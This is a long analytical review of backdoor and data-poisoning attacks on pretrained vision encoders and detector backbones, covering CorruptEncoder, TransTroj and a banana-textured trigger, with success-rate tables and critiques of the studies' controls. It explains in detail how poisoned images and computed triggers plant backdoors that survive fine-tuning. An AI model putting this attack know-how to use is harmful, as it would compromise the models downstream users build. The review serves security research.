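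In networks with batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training, every trigger produced the same label within each of the waste and road-sign tasks. An attacker could therefore reach only one of the two classes in each task. This is a serious limit, because many standard vision networks use batch normalization, and Zhang, Xiao and colleagues saw the same tendency in ResNet, one of the most widely used.

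### CorruptEncoder: poisoned pictures in an honest provider's collection

BadEncoder and NeuBA require control over the encoder's training or weights, so a user can avoid both by downloading only from a trusted provider. This precaution does not stop CorruptEncoder, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*. The attacker only puts poisoned images on the internet and waits for a provider to collect them. The provider then trains the encoder honestly, unaware of the backdoor.

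The attack exploits the random cropping in the provider's contrastive learning. Each poisoned image contains an object from the target class, such as a dog, and the trigger, placed apart from each other on an unrelated background. Sometimes one crop contains only part of the dog and the other contains only the trigger and some background. Training treats the two crops as views of the same thing and makes their features more alike. After many such pairs, the trigger and the dog have similar features. BadEncoder's attacker gets the same result by training the encoder directly.

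The aim is therefore to make such pairs as frequent as possible. For crops of a given size s, their probability is

p₁(s) × p₂(s)

where p₁ is the chance that one crop falls inside the object and p₂ is the chance that the other contains the whole trigger and none of the object. Zhang, Liu and colleagues averaged this product over all crop sizes and worked out which arrangement of the picture makes it largest. Earlier poisoning attacks had no such calculation behind them. One of them put the trigger directly on pictures of the target class, so both crops came from the same object and the link to the trigger stayed weak.

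Zhang, Liu and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the pretraining pictures, using three reference images, and then trained a linear head on the frozen encoder.

| Downstream task | ASR, trigger placed on target-class pictures | ASR, best earlier poisoning attack | ASR, CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 ImageNet classes used in pretraining | 5.5% | 76.7% | 96.2% |
| 100 other ImageNet classes | 14.3% | 53.2% | 89.9% |
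| Breeds of cats and dogs | 4.6% | 45.8% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | 1% | 44.4% | 89% |

One backdoored encoder was also tested on three downstream tasks that all included the target class, a hunting dog. The attack success rates given in the text are 89.9%, 91.6% and 90.1%, but the table lists 92.7% and 90.4% for the last two. Both sets of figures support the conclusion that one poisoned collection can compromise several classifiers, provided that each includes the attacker's class.

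The result for cats and dogs is lower because the trigger leads to the wrong class when the head doesn't recognise the reference object. Zhang, Liu and colleagues replaced some of the poisoned pictures with ones that pair the reference image with other pictures of the same breed, which pulls the reference image towards the middle of its class. With five extra pictures of the breed and the same poisoning rate, the ASR rose from 72.1% to 93.6%.

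Changing how images are cropped during pretraining confirms that the attack relies on the object and the trigger landing in separate crops. Without random cropping, the attack success rate (ASR) on the 100 other ImageNet classes fell from 89.9% to 2%, but the accuracy of a classifier built on a clean encoder trained the same way also fell, from 60.8% to 32.4% on clean images. Taking both crops from nearly the same spot, which rarely separates the object from the trigger, reduced the ASR to 0.9% with a clean accuracy of 56.3%. Only the provider can change the cropping, because the user receives the encoder after pretraining.

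The attack would be harder at full scale. The main experiments used 650 poisoned images in a dataset drawn from 100 ImageNet classes, and the same share of CLIP's training data would be two million images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also found high attack success rates with larger subsets of ImageNet, but even all of ImageNet is far smaller than the datasets used to train current encoders. They also took their reference images from the downstream task's test set, whereas a real attacker would probably have to use similar images from elsewhere.

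### TransTroj and full fine-tuning

BadEncoder and CorruptEncoder both kept the encoder frozen in their main tests. Wang and colleagues designed TransTroj for users who train every weight. The attacker again controls the published encoder and knows nothing about the user's data beyond a guess at one of its classes.

Wang and colleagues reasoned that fine-tuning on clean pictures does nothing to maintain an arbitrary link between a white square and a truck, but does keep the features of real trucks together. If the encoder's ordinary processing already gives a triggered picture features somewhat like a truck's, fine-tuning on real trucks should help preserve the backdoor.

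TransTroj has two stages. In the first, the attacker leaves the clean encoder unchanged and computes a faint pattern that covers the whole image and moves its features towards the average features of ten reference images. In the second, the attacker trains the encoder to bring the triggered image's features still closer to that average, while clean images keep their old features. The aim is for the encoder to give triggered images nearly the same features as genuine images of the target class.

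Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of three backdoored networks on six classification tasks and did the same with networks backdoored by the two older attacks. The table shows the lowest and highest ASR across the six tasks.

| Network | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.04–81.28% | 2.92–13.74% | 98.68–100% |
| VGG-11 | 3.81–75.14% | 48.69–63.88% | 91.47–100% |
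| ViT-B/16 | 0.06–0.41% | 56.30–81.95% | 99.36–100% |

TransTroj did best in every combination of network and task, and it weakened very little during fine-tuning. In the ResNet-18 task where it weakened most, the attack success rate fell from 99.71% after the first epoch to 98.68% after the twentieth. Clean accuracy mostly stayed within one percentage point of the backdoor-free model's, but it fell by more than three points in two of the networks when classifying cat and dog breeds.

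Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of the older backdoors largely to forgetting, but BadEncoder seems to have failed in two different ways. CIFAR-10, one of the six tasks, has ten classes with equal numbers of test images, so a trigger with no effect should score about 10% if the count includes images of the target class, as their definition implies. BadEncoder scored 9.81% in ResNet-18 and 9.64% in VGG-11, which is consistent with fine-tuning having erased the backdoor. It scored 0.09% in ViT-B/16, which is too low for a trigger with no effect and looks more like the case of the truck photograph that led to the wrong class. Some of BadEncoder's poor results may therefore come from a bad match with the target class rather than from retrained weights.

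The computed pattern accounts for much of TransTroj's durability. With a sunflower as the target, Wang and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary patch and kept everything else the same. The attack success rate after fine-tuning dropped from 100% to 68.84% in one task and from nearly 99% to 10.94% and 6.29% in two others. In 2019, Yao and colleagues had similarly found that randomly generated triggers failed on road signs.

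This makes it harder to tell how much of the result comes from a backdoor. A pattern that already pushes a clean encoder's features towards those of sunflowers might fool some classifiers built on that encoder. Jia and colleagues reported a clean-encoder baseline for their white square, but the main comparison for TransTroj does not include one. The second stage may still account for most of the result, since the attack trains the encoder to complete the match.

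TransTroj also worked on CLIP's image encoder. Across three tasks, its attack success rate was 100% both in zero-shot classification and when a classification head was trained on the frozen encoder, and at least 98.85% after full fine-tuning.

In the broadest test, Wang and colleagues planted five triggers in one ResNet-18, each for a different target class, and then fine-tuned copies of the model for five tasks.

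| Downstream task | Target class | ASR | Clean accuracy, honest encoder | Clean accuracy, backdoored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | leopard | 99.89% | 80.11% | 79.75% |
| German road signs | yield sign | 99.98% | 98.54% | 98.80% |
| Caltech 101, objects | sunflower | 98.21% | 96.14% | 95.45% |
| Caltech 256, objects | dog | 99.27% | 82.03% | 81.04% |
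| Breeds of cats and dogs | Samoyed | 99.51% | 88.09% | 87.79% |

The paper describes all five attack success rates as above 99%, but only four were; the sunflower trigger reached 98.21%. Every target class was among the classes of its paired downstream task, so the test shows that one model file can carry several targeted backdoors through full fine-tuning, but not that an attacker can succeed without guessing the downstream classes.

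Wang and colleagues also reset the weights in some of the last layers to random values before fine-tuning a ResNet-18 to classify cat and dog breeds. The attack success rate stayed high until they reset the last four of the 17 convolutional layers, which lowered it from 99.73% to 32.92% and reduced clean accuracy from 88.33% to 79.49%.

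## An ImageNet classifier reused as the frozen backbone of a detector

Developers often build detectors on a backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In work released in 2023 and published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in June 2025, Liu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in such a classifier carries over to the detector. At their highest poisoning rates, the seven existing backdoors they tried worked on more than 96% of triggered images in the classifier but on fewer than 10% in the detector. A backdoor they designed for the switch from classification to detection worked in both.

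### How the detector was built

The attacker in this experiment only adds poisoned pictures to ImageNet. A provider then trains a classifier on the mixture using ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network. This attacker has less power than the ones who planted the latent backdoor and BadEncoder, who controlled the training itself.

The user removes the classifier's head, freezes the backbone and trains a new head on clean pictures. The finished model is a Faster R-CNN for object detection or a Mask R-CNN for instance segmentation. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN by also marking the exact pixels of the object in each box. The new head trains on only 10% of the pictures available for its task.

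Freezing the backbone favours the attacker. When Liu and colleagues retrained part of it, the backdoor weakened considerably. Freezing also makes the results easier to interpret, because the features stay the same apart from the effects of picture size. If the trigger stops working, the cause must be how the new head uses those features.

The attacker's goal is object generation, which means making the detector report an object that isn't there, usually a banana. The trigger is a square patch placed at a random position in the test pictures. It covers about 3.5% of the picture, the same size as in the older patch attacks.

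### Success in the classifier did not predict success in the detector

The first test used ImageNet pictures for both tasks, because many of them come with boxes as well as labels. BadNets, in this comparison, means a fixed patch on ordinary photographs. Blended mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and WaNet bends the whole image slightly. The "textured trigger" is the one that Liu and colleagues designed. The preprint gives these averages over five runs:

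| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR in the classifier | ASR in the detector | Detector's clean mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 54.76 |
| BadNets | 10% | 99.99% | 0.03% | 53.04 |
| Blended | 10% | 99.99% | 9.37% | 53.31 |
| WaNet | 10% | 96.44% | 0.00% | 54.06 |
| Textured trigger | 0.1% | 100% | 88.20% | 53.72 |

A higher poisoning rate did not reliably help the older attacks in the detector. Raising the BadNets poisoning rate from 0.1% to 10% increased its ASR in the classifier from 81.75% to 99.99%, but in the detector only from 0.01% to 0.03%. Blended's ASR in the detector rose from 0.03% to 9.37%, while that of SIG, which lays a faint wave pattern over the image, fell from 1.32% to 0.01%. Two attacks that compute a different pattern for each image reached at most 1.45%, and one designed to survive when a second network learns to copy the first reached 1.78%.

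So a researcher who measures a near-perfect backdoor in a published classifier learns very little about the detectors people will build on it. The ordinary performance figures would not have helped a user either, because the textured trigger lowered the classifier's clean accuracy from 77.70% to 76.93% and the detector's mAP by about one point, roughly the same drops as with the older backdoors.

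The poisoning rate is only 0.1%, but that amounts to 1,300 pictures, all labelled "banana". An average ImageNet class also holds about 1,300, so roughly half of the "banana" pictures in the poisoned collection show the trigger and no banana. Anybody who looked through that class would notice, but users who download pretrained weights usually have no reason to look and may not have the pictures at all.

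### The same attack on COCO

In the first test, the user's pictures came from the same collection as the attacker's, so Liu and colleagues repeated it with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have drawn a box around each object and traced its outline. They also tried three more target classes.

| Target class | Detection ASR | Detection clean mAP | Segmentation ASR | Segmentation clean mAP |
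|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean backbone) | – | 49.38 | – | 52.81 |
| Banana | 99.00% | 49.77 | 99.60% | 51.07 |
| Umbrella | 93.80% | 49.45 | 90.90% | 50.95 |
| Orange | 87.50% | 49.55 | 91.40% | 51.18 |
| Zebra | 86.64% | 49.62 | 88.90% | 50.85 |

The best of the older attacks reached 6.90% in detection and 3.35% in segmentation.

Moving to a new dataset did not weaken the backdoor. For bananas, the ASR was higher on COCO (99.00%) than on ImageNet (88.20%). One possible reason is that COCO has only 80 classes, so a patch with a fruit-like surface could be given fewer other labels. But all four target classes exist in both datasets, so the experiment doesn't show what the trigger would do in a detector that lacks the target class.

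The segmentation figures are only partly independent confirmation of the detection figures, because Mask R-CNN finds and labels regions in the same way as Faster R-CNN and then outlines what is in them. If a trigger makes the model draw a box labeled "banana" around it, the model will usually draw an outline labeled "banana" too.

On clean images, all four backdoored detectors scored slightly above the detector without a backdoor, while the segmentation models lost between 1.6 and 2.0 points. A user who compared several backbones might notice the segmentation loss, but models with the older backdoors also lost between 1.1 and 3.0 points, and ordinary variation between backbones could easily hide a gap of that size.

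Liu and colleagues report broadly similar attack results on ImageNet detection for three other convolutional networks related to ResNet-50.

### What the two success rates count

The two figures in the BadNets row, 99.99% before the change of task and 0.03% after it, are rates of different events, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the backdoor survived.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, with the trigger on the grass. The classifier outputs one label for the whole image, so the attack succeeds when that label changes from "dog" to "banana". The detector outputs a list of objects, and the attack succeeds when the list includes a banana that isn't in the scene, even if the dog is still listed with its correct label and box.

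The closest equivalent of the classifier's error in a detector would be misclassification, such as drawing a box around a dog and labelling it "banana". A backbone poisoned with BadNets might still cause some of these errors in the new detector, and a score for object generation, which measures how often the detector reports objects that aren't there, could miss them.

The difference matters most for attacks that alter the whole image. WaNet distorts all of it, so there is no obvious place for a false banana to appear. Its 0.00% result may mean that the backdoor is gone or that the attack was never suited to this goal. BadNets is a fairer comparison because it also uses a patch, which a detector can put a box around.

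Even with a patch, this attack is harder than poisoning the detector directly. In the generation attack by Chan and colleagues, the attacker adds the trigger to the detector's training images, along with a labelled box centred on it, so the detector learns from explicit examples that the patch is an object with a location. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the detector's head trains only on real objects, without any labelled boxes for the trigger, and the attack succeeds only if the head still treats the patch as an object.

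Relabelling attacks also need careful counting. Dunnett and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on COCO with the regional misclassification attack from *BadDet*. Objects with a trigger received the target label 99.48% of the time, but the detector still reported the true class for 44.74% of them. In those cases the false label is an extra detection, which makes the outcome look rather like generation.

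In describing their metrics, Liu and colleagues define ASR only as the attack's performance on inputs with triggers. The number would also depend on how closely a false box has to fit the patch and how confident the detector has to be. Different choices would probably not change the contrast between 0.03% and 88.20%, but not knowing them makes small differences hard to compare with figures from other papers.

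### One patch in a classifier and in a detector

The example of the dog and the patch on the lawn also helps explain why the BadNets trigger fails. In both models, some cells of the backbone's feature grid cover the patch.

ResNet-50's classification head averages the features over the whole grid and computes a score for every class from that average. During poisoned training, the error is low if the average leads to "banana", regardless of which cells the evidence comes from. It can come from the cells on the patch and from the cells around it, whose features the patch also changes. The cells on the lawn and the dog also contribute to the average.

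In this way, ordinary poisoning can produce the loose link to the trigger and background that Liu and colleagues describe, because the classifier does not need a stronger link to the trigger alone.

Faster R-CNN classifies each proposed region separately instead of averaging features over the whole image. For it to detect the trigger patch as a banana, its region proposal network, which learned to recognize objects from clean photographs, must first propose the patch as an object. The second module must then score "banana" above "background" using only the features inside that box.

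An invented example shows how two backdoors can look identical in a classifier but behave differently in a detector. Suppose the grid has 16 cells, each with a single number, its banana signal. The classifier outputs "banana" if the average over all 16 cells is above 1. The detector's head was trained on real bananas and reports one if the average inside a box is above 5. A real banana covers four cells, and the patch covers one.

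| What the picture contains | Signal in the cells it covers | Signal in every other cell | Average over the picture | Classifier | Detector, for that box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real banana | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | banana | banana |
| Patch, backdoor tied to patch and scene | 2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | banana | background |
| Patch, backdoor tied to patch alone | 20 | 0 | 1.25 | banana | banana |

In the second row, the patch raises the signal slightly across the whole picture. This changes the average, but no region looks much like a banana. In the third row, the whole signal is on the patch, and the detector reports a banana there. The classifier's ASR would be the same in both cases.

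In a real backbone, the separation is never this clean, because the backbone computes many features for every cell and the features of neighbouring cells overlap. The example also leaves out the region proposal network. It still shows why the number of triggered pictures a classifier gets wrong is a poor guide to what a detector will do. It also shows why adding more poison may not help, since more pictures of patches on ordinary scenes only train the network further on the same loose combination.

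### Why banana texture helps

Even if all the evidence were on the patch, there would be another obstacle. As with the Swedish road signs, the new head would not learn to connect the trigger with the target class unless the patch activated some of the features that real bananas activate.

According to Liu and colleagues, detectors and classifiers rely on different features, so a trigger made for one task may not activate the features the other needs. They call this the problem of cross-task activation. A frozen backbone gives the classification and detection heads the same features, so the difference must come from how each head weights them.

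Their remedy is to build the trigger out of texture, which both tasks are likely to use. Earlier researchers had found that image networks depend heavily on texture. Such networks can still classify a photograph that has been cut into pieces and shuffled, as long as the texture inside each piece is intact. Texture also suits a detector because it is local. A small area of banana skin has the same colours and markings whether the head examines the whole picture or a single box.

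The trigger begins as an arbitrary picture, such as one of a cartoon character. Liu and colleagues then use style transfer to keep the picture's shapes but replace its colours and textures with those of real photographs of the target class. If that class is banana, the result is a cartoon character that has the surface of a banana but that a person would still recognise.

Like the computed patterns of the latent backdoor and TransTroj, this textured trigger starts out close to the target class, and training strengthens a connection that already partly exists. Unlike those patterns, it doesn't require the attacker to have the backbone that the provider will eventually train, because a separate, publicly available network measures the textures.

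### Training on the trigger without a scene

Texture does not solve the other problem, the link to the background. To address it, Liu and colleagues replaced the relabelled photographs with a patch on them with pictures of the trigger on a plain white background, each labelled "banana". They varied the trigger's size and position because a detector has to handle objects of many sizes in many places.

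In the invented example, the picture has no lawn or dog, so the network can predict "banana" only from the trigger. Training therefore has to put the signal on the patch rather than in the surrounding cells.

Pictures of the same cartoon on a white background are far more conspicuous in a training set than ordinary photographs with a small patch in one corner. But a standard backdoor scanner flagged the BadNets classifier and not the one backdoored with this method, so the attack is easier to detect in the training data than in the weights.

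### Testing the explanations

If the background explanation is right, the same textured trigger should be much less effective when it is placed on ordinary photographs during poisoned training. Liu and colleagues tested this, as well as two other plain backgrounds.

| Background in the poisoned training pictures | ASR in the detector |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 20.35% |
| Plain grey | 66.21% |
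| Plain black | 70.21% |
| Plain white | 88.20% |

The first and last rows use the same trigger, so texture cannot account for the 68-point drop. This is the paper's strongest evidence for the background explanation. Apparently the network learned other ways to reach the label when the trigger appeared in photographs. The opposite result was plausible, because in a photograph of a dog labeled "banana" the trigger has to outweigh the dog, which could have tied the trigger to the label more strongly than a blank background does.

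The argument about context doesn't explain the difference between the plain backgrounds. None of them has a scene, yet white did 18 points better than black and 22 points better than grey, so the colour around the trigger must matter. Another possible explanation for the whole table is that a trigger on a plain background resembles a product photograph, with one object and a clear edge around it. That might teach the backbone to represent the patch as an object, which would help the patch get past the region proposal network. The published figures fit this explanation about as well as the original one, and both could be true.

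Ordinary photographs with the textured trigger still gave 20.35%, while BadNets at the same poisoning rate gave 0.01%. This comparison is rough because the patches differ in more than texture, but it suggests that texture contributes something even when the background is unfavorable.

The 20.35% figure suggests that the trigger does not succeed mainly because the patch has banana skin on it. If it did, the trigger should have scored well above 20.35% whatever the poisoned pictures looked like. However, Liu and colleagues do not report how often a detector with a clean ResNet-50 backbone mistakes this trigger for a banana.

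Several other tests varied the texture directly:

- They compared the original cartoon, a version with only the colours of the target class, and the full textured version, with bananas and strawberries as targets. The ASR in the detector rose with each step.
- They took textures from different numbers of zebra photographs. With five, the ASR in the detector was 14.80%. It climbed to 91.40% with forty and then stayed at about 89%.
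- They started from four different pictures, three of cartoon characters and one of a flower. Every version exceeded 79%, and the four did about equally well.

In the zebra test, the classifier's ASR was 100% throughout, even with five photographs, but five were far too few for the backdoor to reach the detector. This is expected under the texture explanation, because a classifier can learn almost any consistent pattern, while the detector's new head responds only to patterns that resemble the zebras it trained on. A texture made from only a few photographs may not be typical of zebras. Jia and colleagues had a comparable problem with BadEncoder when the downstream classifier did not recognise the truck in their reference photograph.

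The starting picture mattered little, which also suggests that the head responds much more to the trigger's surface than to its outline.

More texture helped only up to a point. When Liu and colleagues varied the balance between keeping the original picture and copying the texture, the ASR was 88.42% at the best balance, 34.62% with too little texture and 23.91% with too much. They suspect that too much texture makes the trigger so similar to the target class that training cannot easily attach a backdoor to it. This may be because a network that already classifies the trigger as a banana makes no error on the poisoned pictures, so training has nothing to correct and builds no special connection. If so, the successful trigger has enough banana texture for the new head to respond to it, but differs enough from a banana for the backbone to learn it as something separate. This explanation is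 a guess, and strong texture transfer may also just produce a poor picture.

The size of the patch had a large effect as well.

| Width of the square patch, in pixels | Area relative to the default | ASR in the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 42.10% |
| 60 | 56% | 67.34% |
| 80 (default) | 100% | 88.20% |
| 100 | 156% | 89.84% |

This fits the idea that the trigger has to fill a region on its own. A smaller patch covers fewer cells of the feature grid, and the features in those cells mix in more of its surroundings. But even without a backdoor, detectors miss small bananas more often than large ones, so the test can't distinguish a weak backdoor from the ordinary difficulty of detecting small objects.

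The patch's size limits an attacker in practice. A patch that covers 3.5% of a square image is nearly a fifth as wide as the image. On a street, it would have to be a large poster or something close to the camera. At half that width, the detector missed the patch more often than not.

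## Detectors with retrained, larger or self-supervised backbones

The textured banana trigger reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.20% in a detector whose ResNet-50 backbone stayed frozen. Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on a partly retrained backbone, an encoder trained without labels, larger transformer networks and detectors that locate cars in three dimensions. The ASR was lower in all of these tests, and in some the backdoor noticeably reduced the detector's accuracy.

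The tests also raise doubt about the main result, because even a detector with no backdoor might mistake a patch with the surface of a banana for a banana.

### Retraining part of the backbone

ResNet-50 processes an image in five stages. Liu and colleagues retrained the later stages of the backdoored backbone on clean images from the ImageNet detection task. They tested three versions, retraining only the fifth stage, the last two stages, or the last three. They kept the first two stages fixed in every version because those stages mostly respond to simple visual features and developers often leave them unchanged.

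After six epochs, the attack success rate fell from 88.20% to below 20%, and in one set of runs it ended between 10% and 20%. The detector's accuracy on clean images rose over the same period. A developer who retrains the backbone for better accuracy would therefore weaken this backdoor, even without knowing it was there.

Even the mildest form of retraining changes much of the backbone, since the fifth stage of ResNet-50 holds well over half of its weights. That stage is also the last before the head, so changing it directly alters the features the head uses.

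Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the neurons that carry the backdoor also help to process clean pictures, so training on clean pictures changes the backdoor too. This is plausible and fits the slow fading of the BadNets backdoor when Bober-Irizar and colleagues retrained a German road-sign model on Belgian signs. But the retraining may instead have changed the features of real bananas while the trigger's features stayed the same. The ASR would fall in either case, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

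The ASR did not fall all the way to zero, as it did for the latent backdoor, where it dropped from 100% to 0% once retraining reached the attacker's layer. Liu and colleagues point out that an ASR of 10–20% is still higher than most older attacks achieved in a detector with a frozen backbone.

They write in their ethical statement that users can remove the backdoor by fully fine-tuning the backbone, but in their discussion of limitations they say only that fine-tuning may reduce it to some extent. The runs they describe support the weaker claim, because the first two stages never changed and some triggers still worked at the end. Full fine-tuning would probably weaken the backdoor at least as much, but those runs don't show that it would bring the ASR to zero.

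### How often developers freeze a detector's backbone

The 88.20% figure matters most if developers build detectors on frozen backbones, and recent work gives them a reason not to. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, compared several ways of adapting large pretrained backbones to detection on COCO. The backbones were DINOv2, which Meta trained without labels; SigLIP2, which Google trained on images with text; and SAM, which Meta trained to outline objects. The detection head was a DETR, a one-stage design that uses a transformer to predict the boxes.

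| Backbone | mAP, frozen | mAP, LoRA | mAP, only the last block trained | mAP, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 50.6 | 52.2 | 52.6 | 55.7 |
| SigLIP2 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 54.6 |
| SAM | 48.3 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 52.6 |

Freezing the backbone lowered mAP by 4.3 to 5.1 points compared with full fine-tuning. The head received features only from the backbone's last layer, which can adapt to detection only if the backbone is trainable, so the gap may be somewhat smaller in other designs.

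Freezing still has practical advantages. Full fine-tuning changed about 86 million weights in each of these backbones, and a company that fully fine-tunes for five tasks has to store and run five backbones. One frozen backbone can serve all five tasks.

Xiong and colleagues propose adding small trainable modules to an otherwise frozen backbone. Their method trains 1.48 million weights and reached 54.4 mAP with DINOv2, 1.3 points below full fine-tuning. If methods like this become common, many detectors will have backbones that are neither frozen nor fully retrained. Liu and colleagues did not test their backdoor under such methods. Their retraining results are a poor guide to how it would carry over, because added modules leave all the downloaded weights unchanged.

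*Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* describes fine-tuning from ImageNet weights as the standard practice in factory inspection, and reports that the right choice of pretrained weights depends on the type of image. On X-ray images of metal castings, ImageNet weights did better than DINOv3 weights whether or not the backbone was frozen, so downloading an ImageNet classifier like the one in the banana experiment is still realistic.

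None of this work measures how many developers freeze their backbones, but it suggests that developers who care most about accuracy will train at least part of the backbone. For them, the 10–20% figure is a better guide than 88.20%.

### An encoder trained without labels

An encoder trained by contrastive learning has no "banana" label for the attacker to attach the trigger to. Liu and colleagues therefore adapted their attack to a ResNet-50 encoder that Google had trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method.

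The attacker further trains the clean encoder with feature matching, as in BadEncoder. The triggered images show the banana-textured patch on a white background, and the reference images are 40 photos of bananas. Developers then build a COCO detector on the frozen encoder.

| Encoder | Classification accuracy | Classification ASR | Detector's clean mAP | Detection ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67.76% | not given | 46.63 | not given |
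| BadEncoder | 62.95% | 73.71% | 48.80 | 0.40% |
| Textured trigger | 65.76% | 98.38% | 51.23 | 37.60% |

Like the older attacks on ImageNet classifiers, BadEncoder has a high ASR in classification and a near-zero ASR in detection. The textured trigger did far better in detection, but its ASR there was still less than half of its ASR in classification.

One reason may be that a ResNet-50 encoder normally averages its features over the whole picture before the attack matches them. So even with a white background, the attack doesn't require the cells on the patch to look like the cells on a banana.

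The detector built on the backdoored encoder also scored 4.6 points of mAP higher than the one built on the clean encoder, so a developer comparing the two by mAP would have chosen the backdoored one. Liu and colleagues do not explain the gain. Their notation suggests that the attacker used 1% of the downstream task's training images to keep the encoder's ordinary features stable. If so, this attacker had access to some of the user's data, unlike the attacker in the main experiment.

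The attack differs from BadEncoder in both the trigger's texture and the background of the poisoned pictures, so comparing the two does not isolate a single cause. The comparison also does not test whether the texture works by itself, because BadEncoder's trigger has no banana texture.

### Larger transformer backbones

Poisoning a very large network's training data from the start is hard for an attacker to arrange, and simulating it takes a researcher a lot of compute. For their largest models, Liu and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker downloads a clean network, trains it briefly on a small poisoned set and publishes the result on a page that resembles the original network's page.

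The attack was tested on two versions of ViTAEv2, a transformer-based image network, with 0.1 and 0.6 billion weights. The poisoned set held only about 1,300 ImageNet pictures, roughly a fifth of which carried the trigger. To protect clean accuracy, the attacker kept the early layers fixed and changed the others in small steps.

| Backbone | Classification accuracy | Classification ASR | COCO detector's clean mAP | Detection ASR |
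|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTAEv2-B, clean | 84.71% | 100.00% | 54.60 | 0.70% |
| ViTAEv2-B, backdoored | 80.76% | 100.00% | 50.10 | 52.90% |
| ViTAEv2-H, backdoored | 78.18% | 100.00% | 52.70 | 55.60% |

A few hundred images containing the trigger were enough to make a detector detect a nonexistent banana about half the time. The larger network was no safer than the smaller one, though two networks are too few to show a trend.

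The backdoor lowered the smaller network's classification accuracy by 4.0 points and its mAP by 4.5 points, compared with about one point each for ResNet-50. The table has no clean version of the larger network, but the backdoored version's accuracy of 78.18% is below that of the clean smaller network, which has a sixth as many weights. A larger model of the same family would normally be more accurate. Anyone who compared either backdoored model's accuracy with the figure published for the original would have had reason to be suspicious.

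### False cars in three dimensions

Liu and colleagues' test furthest from the original classifier was three-dimensional detection from a single camera. The detector must estimate each car's distance, size and orientation, as well as its position in the image. They used KITTI, a dataset of street scenes recorded from a car, and changed the target class to "car".

The experiments used two detectors, SMOKE with a DLA34 backbone and ImVoxelNet with a ResNet-50. Each backbone was first trained on ImageNet classification, with or without the backdoor, and the detector was then adapted to KITTI. In the average precision figures below, a box is correct only if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.7. KITTI sorts its cars into three levels of difficulty.

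| Detector and backbone | Precision, easy | Precision, moderate | Precision, hard | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOKE, clean | 15.56 | 13.97 | 13.60 | 0.00% |
| SMOKE, backdoored | 12.93 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 11.86% |
| ImVoxelNet, clean | 24.10 | 18.16 | 17.01 | 0.00% |
| ImVoxelNet, backdoored | 19.10 | 15.22 | 13.67 | 10.40% |

The trigger produced a false car in roughly one test in nine. Liu and colleagues ask readers to judge this rate against the detectors' ordinary performance. That is partly fair, because a detector that often misses or misplaces real cars will probably also fail to produce many of the false ones the attacker wants.

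The low ASR may come from retraining the backbones rather than from the difficulty of 3D detection. The detectors were fine-tuned on KITTI, but the description of this test does not make clear whether their backbones stayed frozen. If they did not, the experiment would be weak evidence about the effect of 3D detection itself.

The backdoored detectors also lost between 13% and 21% of their clean precision. This is a large loss for a developer to accept, but only someone who had also trained a clean version would notice it.

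An ASR of 10% could still matter on the road, because a car's camera captures many frames a second and one falsely detected car might be enough to make the vehicle brake. But neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a trigger that fails in one will often fail in the next. The ASR on separate images therefore does not give the chance of a false detection during a drive.

### Whether a clean detector would report a banana too

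Researchers can attribute a trigger's effect to a backdoor only if the trigger works much less well without one. The natural control is to train the same detector in the same way with a clean backbone, then test it with the same trigger.

This control is especially important for a trigger made from banana texture. Liu and colleagues computed the trigger so that VGG-16, a separate image network, would respond to its texture much as it responds to real bananas. They compared the responses using statistics of which features occur together, ignoring where in the picture they occur. Different networks trained on photographs tend to learn similar features, so a clean ResNet-50 may also respond to the patch somewhat as it does to a banana. The patch then only needs to resemble a banana more than it resembles background.

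| Detector | ASR, clean backbone | ASR, backdoored backbone |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet pictures | not given | 88.20% |
| ResNet-50, COCO, target "banana" | not given | 99.00% |
| SimCLR encoder, COCO | not given | 37.60% |
| ViTAEv2-B, COCO | 0.70% | 52.90% |
| ViTAEv2-H, COCO | not given | 55.60% |
| SMOKE, KITTI | 0.00% | 11.86% |
| ImVoxelNet, KITTI | 0.00% | 10.40% |

The preprint's main tables don't report ASR for clean ResNet-50 backbones, so they don't show how often the trigger works without a backdoor. That control exists for ViTAEv2-B and the two car detectors, and in all three the trigger had almost no effect on the clean models. For ViTAEv2-B, the backdoor accounts for about 52 of the 52.9 percentage points of ASR.

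That is good evidence that the attack plants a real backdoor, but it does not settle how to interpret the ResNet-50 figures, because ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and may respond to banana texture more strongly than a transformer does. The car detectors are even weaker evidence about bananas, because their trigger imitates the surface of a car.

Most of ResNet-50's 88.20% probably comes from the backdoor, though the evidence is indirect. The same trigger reached an ASR of 20.35% after poisoned training on ordinary photographs, and a clean backbone should respond to the patch less often than that. This reasoning does not apply to the 99.00% on COCO, because the detector had different classes to choose from and nobody ran the same comparison.

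The classification column for ViTAEv2 implies that even the clean classifier labelled every picture with the trigger as a banana. This is surprising for a network with no backdoor, so the figure may be a mistake in the table. Liu and colleagues do not comment on it.

A patch might still fool a clean classifier and leave a clean detector unaffected. If the classifier used the common image size of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch 80 pixels wide would cover about 13% of the image, compared with 3.5% in the detection tests. A classifier must also assign every image to one of its classes, while a detector can label a region as containing no object.

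If the pre-attack figure is right, the patch worked just as well before the attack, so the backdoored ViTAEv2 models' 100% classification ASR is not evidence of a backdoor. The 0.70% beside that figure may also be unreliable if the figure is wrong.

### Patterns that fool models with nothing planted

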